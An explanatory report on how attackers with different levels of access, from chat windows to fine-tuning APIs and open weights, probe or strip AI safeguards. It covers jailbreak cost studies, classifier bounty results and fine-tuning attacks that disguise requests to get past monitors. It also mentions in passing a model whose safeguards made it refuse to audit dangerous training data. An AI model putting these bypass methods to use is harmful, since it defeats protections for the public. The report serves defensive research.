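# How access tiers and open weights affect attackers' ability to probe and bypass AI safeguards

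## What are AI safeguards, and what kinds of access can an attacker have?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping someone do harm, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Developers build some safeguards into the model and run others separately on the computers that host it.

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which respond to text with text. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. A closed model runs only on computers that its provider controls or authorises, so customers can send requests and receive answers but never get the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Several kinds of access lie between a public chat window and a full copy of the weights, and each gives an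 attacker who wants a harmful answer different options.

A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, in anything from minutes to many hours. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the most heavily guarded of its Claude models, that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The Institute defends safeguards as a way to delay attackers. Capabilities become cheaper to reproduce over time, so safeguards on a few models cannot permanently keep a capability from attackers. They can, however, create an adaptation buffer, which is the time between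 defenders knowing of a capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply.

### The layers a request meets

A request to a well-guarded closed model goes through account checks, an input classifier, the model's refusal training and an output classifier, and the provider may review it later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes these safeguards in detail. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so its report is a better guide to which safeguards companies use than to how well they work.

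Account checks happen before any text reaches the model. The provider decides who may open an account, what proof of identity to ask for, and which access tier the customer gets. Each tier has its own entry conditions and safeguards. These checks run on the provider's servers and work only for facts the provider can verify. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

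The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is an AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that labels requests or answers as harmful so that the provider can block them. It also runs on the provider's servers, separately from the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can make one quickly by giving a general language model written instructions for judging each text, but this adds computing costs and delay to every request. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build and usually costs less to run. A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss a harmful purpose that is apparent only across many requests.

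The provider also has to choose the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. For Fable 5, Anthropic set it low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, a band the company calls a safety margin. Honest users have more requests wrongly blocked as a result, but an attacker who slips slightly past the threshold can get help only with requests that pose little danger. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The notice helps honest customers, but it also lets anyone probing the system see which requests were blocked.

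A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still decline it because of refusal training. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals, or by rewarding it for answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. This training changes the weights, so any copy of the weights includes the safeguard. It changes how the model tends to answer but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Companies also keep versions without refusal training, called helpful-only models, for internal work and trusted testers.

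Some developers intervene earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. This safeguard is also built into the weights. Filtering removes some useful knowledge too, because vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same biology. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

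The output classifier checks the model's answer and can stop it before it reaches the user. In some systems, it does this while the model is still generating the answer. A provider can also add probes, which are very simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity instead of its text. Probes are fast and take little compute, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model. The output classifier and the probes both run on the provider's servers.

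The last safeguard is review of past conversations, using records the provider keeps. Automated systems search these records for patterns of misuse, staff read some of what those systems flag, and the provider can close an account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Review cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but it can connect requests that looked harmless one at a time.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by a large group of experts, separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that monitor and control a model while it runs. Refusal training and data filtering are in the first group. The other safeguards in the sequence stay on the provider's side, so someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to use them.

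### Kinds of access

Security researchers usually grade access by how much of a system a person can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access is full access, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access as access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

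These grades come from a debate about what access outside evaluators need, and they only partly fit attackers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a helpful-only model with its classifiers switched off as black-box access, because the tester still only sends and reads text. Yet someone with that access has hardly any safeguards left to bypass. For attackers, what they can see and change matters more, as does what the provider can monitor and revoke.

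| Kind of access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | What the provider can see | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Answers, refusals and any block notices | Only the text they send | Requests, answers and the account behind them | The account; the provider can also repair a weakness for all users at once |
| API | The same, in bulk; from some providers also word probabilities | The text they send and some settings | Requests, answers and the paying customer, but not always the people who use that customer's product | The customer's access; repairs reach everyone |
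| Fine-tuning API | How the model behaves before and after their training | The weights of a copy that stays on the provider's servers | The training examples and all later use | The altered copy and the account |
| Restricted tier with fewer safeguards | Answers that the public version would block | The text they send; for some testers, whether the classifiers run | Requests and answers from approved customers | Membership of the tier, but not answers already given |
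| Inside knowledge of the defences | Thresholds, filter designs, known weaknesses, sometimes a classifier itself | Nothing directly | Little, until the attacker uses the knowledge in a request | Not the knowledge; the provider can change the defences so that it goes out of date |
| Stolen copy | The weights and everything the model computes | Everything in the model | Nothing of its later use | In practice nothing |
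| Public weights | The same, often with the developer's documentation | Everything in the model | Nothing of private use | Nothing; hosting sites can delete their copies, but not other people's |

An API is the programming interface through which customers send requests to a closed model. Its main advantage over a chat window is that a program can send far more variations of a request than a person can type. Some APIs also return word probabilities, which reveal more about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used these probabilities to infer details of a model's size and internal design.

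With a fine-tuning API, the customer supplies the examples and the provider trains the model on its own machines. The provider can therefore screen the examples and compare the model's behaviour before and after training, two controls that the Frontier Model Forum suggests.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, are an example of a restricted tier. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Because the model is the same, safeguards and a list of approved customers are almost all that keeps the public from the most powerful cyber capabilities.

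Inside knowledge can add to any other kind of access, and might come from an employee or an evaluator with poor security. Charnock and colleagues describe what a company may tell evaluators about its defences, from a list of safeguards up to filter thresholds, classifier weights and the hostile prompts used in safety training. They think leaks are unlikely and expect companies to manage the risk, but they also think these details could help adversaries. Their paper classifies access and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how much the details would help.

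A stolen copy of a model's weights gives its holder the same technical powers as public weights. But the developer meant to keep the stolen model closed, and closed models are on average more capable, as Bengio and colleagues point out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also classifies distillation, which is training one model to imitate another using the other's answers, as model theft. Distillation requires no break-in, and it produces an imitation rather than the original weights.

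### Studying a safeguard and removing it

An attacker can study a safeguard while it is in place to learn where it fails, or remove it and run the model without it. These approaches require different kinds of access, and the provider has different ways to respond to them.

An attacker can start studying a model's safeguards just by sending inputs and reading the answers, noting which inputs are blocked and looking for a gap. On a closed model, every attempt passes through the provider's servers, so the provider has a chance to notice and can close the account. It can also repair a gap once it learns of it, so a jailbreak may stop working at any time. When Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier by the end of the month. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms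 in ordinary coding work.

To remove safeguards, an attacker needs control over the weights or the machine that runs them. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers and train it not to refuse. The provider doesn't see any of this, and later fixes won't reach that copy unless its holder installs them.

Some access falls between the two. A customer of a fine-tuning API may weaken the model's refusal training, but the provider's classifiers still check requests and answers. In a restricted tier, the provider lifts some safeguards but can still monitor users and revoke their access. Inside knowledge doesn't remove any safeguards, but it can help an attacker find a gap faster. Someone who has the weights can both remove safeguards and find gaps faster. They can also look for weaknesses in private and then try them on a similar closed model. Researchers call this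 transfer when a weakness found on one model also works on another.

A safeguard's measured strength therefore depends on the access its testers had. A red team is a group that a developer pays or authorises to attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the team has only a chat window, its result measures how well the safeguard resists probing, but not its tamper resistance, which is how well it survives deliberate changes to the model. Similarly, a classifier that withstands expert attacks for hours gives no protection when someone runs the model on a computer without it.

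### Why the problem is hard to specify

Researchers attacked and defended machine-learning systems long before chatbots, in a field called adversarial machine learning. Its standard problem concerned programs that label images. The attacker takes an image *x* with correct label *y*, adds a small change *δ*, and wins if the classifier *f* gets the label wrong:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, where no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its full range.

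Both the attacker's powers and what counts as success are precisely defined here, so researchers can compare defences numerically and prove guarantees for some of them. Even so, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Language models lack such limits. Any text might draw out a harmful answer, so defenders have no small region of inputs to search or certify. It is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work, and that some apparent successes teach the user nothing new, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful text.

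Attackers can also do more to the model than before. With image classifiers, the strongest attacker was allowed to read the weights but not change them. This limit made sense because anyone who could retrain a classifier could simply train it to fail. An attacker who wants information from a language model does not need to preserve its other abilities, so retraining it or removing parts of it becomes a serious attack. Anyone defending a model with public weights therefore has to plan for any training an attacker might do, as well as any text they might enter.

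That freedom has a limit, because changes that damage the model too much also spoil the answer. The UK AI Security Institute allows for this in its tests, where a strong universal jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Not everyone accepts that the new problem is harder. Rando and colleagues report the view that jailbreaks may be simpler to prevent in principle, since the defender has to prevent a behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier must still give every label where it is correct. Others hold that a layered system with a low enough failure rate may be sufficient without proof.

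This lack of a definition was central to the argument over Fable 5. The Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the US government's export controls. Anthropic classed the same bypass as minor, arguing that weaker models could do the same work and that the requests fell within its safety margin. The company was judging its own product, but no one else had an agreed standard to apply either. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it covers, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it.

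## How hard is it to get past safeguards with ordinary access alone?

An attacker with ordinary access has only a chat window or a standard API account, so every safeguard stays in place. Published tests under these conditions give very different results. An automated search found universal jailbreaks on one leading model at an average cost of about $58 each, while paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours on another system without finding any.

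### What a reply tells an attacker

An attacker learns little from a single reply, because a refusal usually doesn't reveal what made the request unacceptable. Over many attempts, the attacker can compare requests that got through with similar ones that failed and work out roughly what the safeguards allow. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that one succeeds by luck, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

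The technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). It also ran more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a request or add context after a refusal. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the attacks in conversation succeeded. The success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models.

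Cisco's comparison doesn't show how much of this rise came from learning from refusals, because a conversation also lets an attacker build up context gradually. Adapting doesn't always help, since Amazon's three Nova models resisted the conversations better than the single prompts. Success rates also depended on a model's settings. Attacks in conversation succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but only about half as often when its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, was on.

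Tests that use only fixed prompts can miss much of what a persistent attacker could do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied eleven known jailbreak techniques to 264 harmful requests on eight models. The models had open weights, but the testers only sent prompts, as an ordinary user would. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or rejected them for looking like jailbreaks. The automated judges also tended to label safe answers as unsafe. A small rise on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand someone who keeps trying.

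Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The article gives no figures for how much they weaken.

### Block notices

Providers can make refusals more or less informative, and attackers learn more from each attempt when they know that a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic shows Fable 5 users a notice when this happens, so an attacker knows that a classifier intervened and that the answer came from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Without the notice, the attacker would have to guess whether Fable 5 had misunderstood the request, given a deliberately vague answer or never received it.

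Honest users need the same information. A programmer who asked Fable 5 to check some code and silently got an answer from a weaker model might trust a check that missed serious faults. They also wouldn't know to reword the request or complain about the error. This matters more for Fable 5 than for most models because of its wide safety margin. Hiding the switch might not work for long, since an attacker could notice that the answers had become worse.

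The same margin limits what an attacker gains from the notices, because they show only where blocking begins. Anthropic calls getting just past that point a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more serious and unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It did not estimate how much the notices help attackers, so it is hard to say whether their benefit to honest users outweighs that help.

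### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. On one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The other required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long.

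Two unnamed systems can't establish a trend, and part of the gap may reflect a known weakness that one provider hadn't fixed. But the Institute did see real progress in defences against biological misuse, which it attributes to extra layers of safeguards and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. The safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025 could still be bypassed.

The results also varied between providers at the same point in time. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to bypass. The Institute attributes the difference mostly to how much work each company has done on its defences and which of its systems it chooses to protect.

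A single system's safeguards can also be strong on one subject and weak on another. The Institute's experts often found it much easier to get harmful answers on subjects other than biological misuse. A provider may have trained a classifier for biology alone, which leaves other subjects to the model's refusal training. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block, because blocking them affects fewer honest customers. Even within one subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

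The Institute found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, even though a better understanding of requests might be expected to help. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, so the figure may not apply exactly to chat. Greater capability could also make a system easier to attack, because a strong model may decode a disguised request that the weaker classifier guarding it cannot.

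### What an automated search costs

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures the difficulty of bypassing safeguards in dollars instead of hours. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading closed models through their providers' APIs in June and July 2026. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

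The team tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. The remaining attacks had to work on half of another 24 requests before the team tried them on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

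| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, so the expert mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses. Newer models were not always safer. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

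The dollar figures need some care. The $58 and $278 are averages, which Timm and colleagues get by dividing the total cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They also estimate what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend, using roughly this formula:

cost ≈ price of one attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts spent on each attack

This estimate corrects for near-duplicate attacks. Depending on the domain, it is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the search found nothing.

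The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same formula and a statistical rule for searches that find nothing. If *n* attacks drawn at random all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/*n* of all such attacks work. After 1,000 failures, that is fewer than about 3 in 1,000. The $14,200 is therefore the least an attacker would probably have to spend, not what FAR.AI spent. It assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and draws from the same pool of techniques. An attacker without the software might spend more, and one with a better technique might spend much less.

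FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates these results by claiming that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 reached the 75% mark in biology.

The absence of biology jailbreaks is uncertain. Timm and colleagues used automated judges to decide whether each answer was harmful, and checked the judges against human labels on 600 examples. The judges rarely called a safe answer harmful, but they missed about 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% mark. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the judges did record the ten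 biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but they could still have hidden some jailbreaks on the newer models. The finding of no jailbreaks is stronger evidence in cyber, where the judges missed only 11% of successes.

Tests like this one can prove that a model is weak but not that it is strong. FAR.AI used known techniques in fixed combinations and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Those attacks cost more to run, but Timm and colleagues note that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were therefore at least as weak as the results show, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might do worse in a harder test.

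FAR.AI has turned the test into a minimum standard for leading models. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. A company whose model fails can copy defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, such as classifiers that check both requests and answers.

### Classifiers under paid attack

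Anthropic has published more detail than most about how one such defence performed over long periods of attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an input classifier and an output classifier from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what to allow and what to block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of school-level topics but block help with buying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model wrote thousands of example requests and answers from these rules, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them.

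The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because the attacker they feared most was someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. That person needs help with many separate steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a trick that works once is of little use. They need a method that gets detailed and accurate answers nearly every time.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. Based on usage records, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent at least 3,000 hours on this and probably closer to 4,700. No one succeeded on all ten questions. One person appeared to, but only because the surrounding software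 had a fault and kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks did not include this version, so they don't show how well it would hold up against human attackers.

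Later testing did find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further paid attacks on this design and three successors, using eight questions instead of ten. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it got them to all eight.

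| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers | Added computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 |
| Two stages: a cheap classifier, then a costlier one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
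| Final version: a probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The original output classifier checked each answer without the request, and testers exploited this gap. Its replacement checks both together, so it is harder to attack but more expensive to run. The final version saves money by first running a probe, which passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. When Anthropic tried the system on live traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

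Paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues call this their strongest result, but the numbers are small. At the two-stage system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would also have produced only one or two vulnerabilities. The test shows that the final version is much cheaper and held up well, but not that it is more robust than the version before it.

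Results for the two-stage system also depended on who was testing it. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty programme, who are not included in the table, did so with automated tools and considerable effort. All the target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results don't show how the same model would respond to a request for help with fraud or hacking.

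### Effort and harm

The time it takes to find a jailbreak is a poor measure of the harm it could do. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours might take a novice far longer, as the UK AI Security Institute expects, or the novice might never find it. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work. The Institute's expert did this in the ten-minute case, using a weakness already described publicly. How long a jailbreak stays useful then depends mainly on how quickly the provider fixes the weakness.

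A harmful answer may also be wrong. The Institute warns that its measure of how often a model complies doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable because it has to handle a strange request as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4. The model normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but this fell to 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who can't check the answers would have trouble using a model that gets more than half of such questions wrong.

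Defenders may not be able to rely on this loss for long. Timm and colleagues cite more recent research in which the loss disappeared as models became more capable. The judges in their own study checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so the number of jailbreaks on the leaderboard doesn't show how much help an attacker would get.

The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a rating system with criteria much like those Anthropic proposed. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the system scores a jailbreak's severity separately from how easy it is to find and use, and gives the most weight to the capability the jailbreak adds. A jailbreak that took ten minutes could score higher on added capability than one that took an expert 100 hours, if the slower one only unlocked help that weaker models give freely. The first version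 covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it during the comment period.

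## Do fine-tuning access and inside information make safeguards easier to defeat?

Fine-tuning access lets a customer change the model itself, and experiments have repeatedly shown that this can defeat its safeguards. Inside information about the safeguards probably helps an attacker too, but the evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from government testers who also had expertise, plenty of time and regular contact with the developers.

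### What a fine-tuning API changes

Businesses use fine-tuning to make a model better at a narrow job, such as sorting documents or writing in a fixed format. Each training example pairs a request with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The fine-tuned model stays on OpenAI's computers.

An attacker can use the same service to undo refusal training. Researchers writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) removed many of a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's API for $0.20. The model then answered a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although they had not trained it on those tasks. They concluded that fine-tuning had exposed abilities the model already had. In a second experiment, 10 to 100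 examples were enough to remove safeguards, even though content filters flagged none of them.

Providers have added checks since then, but the UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2025 that fine-tuning APIs may create weaknesses that are "difficult to mitigate". Honest customers can also make a model less safe by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning lowers safety and makes safety test results less consistent. A provider therefore can't assume that a customer whose model has become less safe is an attacker, or that a model that passes a safety test once would pass it again.

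### Screening the data and testing the model

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for the OpenAI models that customers can fine-tune on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity level. After training, it tests the new model in simulated conversations and blocks it if it gives harmful answers too often. None of the four categories is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

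Customers can't change the thresholds, but Microsoft tells them which categories their data or model failed and doesn't charge them for the failed job. Telling customers why a job failed involves the same trade-off as telling chat users that a message was blocked.

OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning study reproduces the log of one job, in which OpenAI spent about 13 minutes checking a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini against its usage policies before making the model available. The researchers had trained the model on harmless general-purpose data, and they took its results as an encouraging sign that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service.

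A deliberate attack is harder to catch. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's API to train eight models with attacks from earlier research and five for harmless purposes. Each example in the malicious files looked harmless on its own, so ordinary data screening caught none of the eight attacks. The researchers chose the attacks partly for this reason, so screening may still stop cruder attempts.

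Standard test questions also missed much of the harmful behavior in the finished models. Many of the models seemed fairly safe on a set of 330 harmful requests and gave harmful answers only under conditions that the attacker had built in through the training data, so a tester who doesn't know those conditions may see nothing wrong.

Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditing agent, an AI system that can read the training data, question the versions of the model from before and after training, and design tests based on what it finds. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it 20 times on each model with each set of tools and measured how many malicious jobs it caught at a given rate of false alarms.

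| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs caught at 1% false alarms | Malicious jobs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The standard set of harmful requests only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and tailored tests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the whole training file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
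| The same, with the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate at 1% false alarms, 56.2%, is uncertain because the harmless group contained only five models, each audited 20 times, so a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. If the provider tolerated no false alarms, the same set of tools would catch only 6.2% of the malicious jobs. The drop to 4.2% in the fifth row also shows how much one or two audits can change the result.

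Even a 1% false-alarm rate could cause trouble for a large service, because most customers are honest. If *p* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one job in 1,000 were malicious, then with the agent's best figures, only about 5% of alarms would be real, and 44% of the attackers would still go undetected. The actual share could be higher or lower, but staff would probably have to review many harmless jobs for each attack they caught.

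Some of the agent's false alarms were partly justified. One harmless model, which the researchers had trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't much use. An OpenAI customer also complained about a false alarm in a forum thread titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, writing that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests after training on data that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

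Repeating the audit improves detection. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits of each job caught 49.4% of malicious jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A more capable agent might also do better, but Egler and colleagues couldn't simply use Claude Opus 4, the strongest Claude model at the time, because its safeguards made it refuse to examine some of the dangerous material.

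*CANARY* (2026), a preprint, proposes comparing a model's internal activity before and after training to detect harmful training. This requires neither generated answers nor examples already labelled as harmful. The preprint argues that a provider can't rely on testing the model's answers or comparing its weights when only 1% to 5% of the training examples are harmful.

### Watching the altered model in use

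A provider that misses an attack during training can still catch it when the customer starts asking for harmful answers, because its usual classifiers still check requests and answers. However, some fine-tuning attacks teach the model to communicate in a disguised form that those classifiers can't read.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested whether probes, which read the model's internal activity instead of its text, could catch such disguised requests. The probes detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, including requests disguised in ways that the probes hadn't been trained on. They did better than a separate AI model that read the text, and better than the altered model itself, whose judgement an attacker can corrupt through the training data.

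This is a much better result than Egler and colleagues got, but the two tests aren't comparable. The probes checked individual requests to seven models, all altered by attacks from one family, and the probes' false-alarm rates ranged from low to moderate. The researchers left at least one other kind of covert attack for later work. The auditing agent faced a wider range of attacks and had to judge each model before anyone used it.

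These checks all require the provider to hold the model, so they don't help when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights on their own computer.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used the service lost the ability to create new training jobs on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the company considers fine-tuning too dangerous.

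The limited choice of models also restricts what an attacker can gain. In June 2026, OpenAI's guide listed only three models for this kind of training, all from the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025. An attacker who got past every check would therefore have a model with weakened safeguards, but one that was more than a year old.

Other services still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) expanded fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini to more than 13 Azure regions in April, and Google Cloud offers it for several closed Gemini models.

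### What companies gave government testers

Inside information is harder to study than fine-tuning because companies rarely give it to people trying to defeat their safeguards. The best evidence comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both posted on 12 September 2025, describe these tests.

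| | Anthropic | OpenAI, tests on biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Models and safeguards | Early versions of its classifiers; models ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Safeguard prototypes; helpful-only models; some safeguards and all account bans switched off |
| Information | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, detailed content rules and live classifier scores | Internal policy on biological misuse; the written reasoning of AI systems that monitor conversations |
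| Contact with the developer | Daily at critical times | About once a week from May to August 2025 |
| Weaknesses found | Five examples, with no total | More than a dozen detailed reports |
| Time taken to fix them | Not published | Not published |

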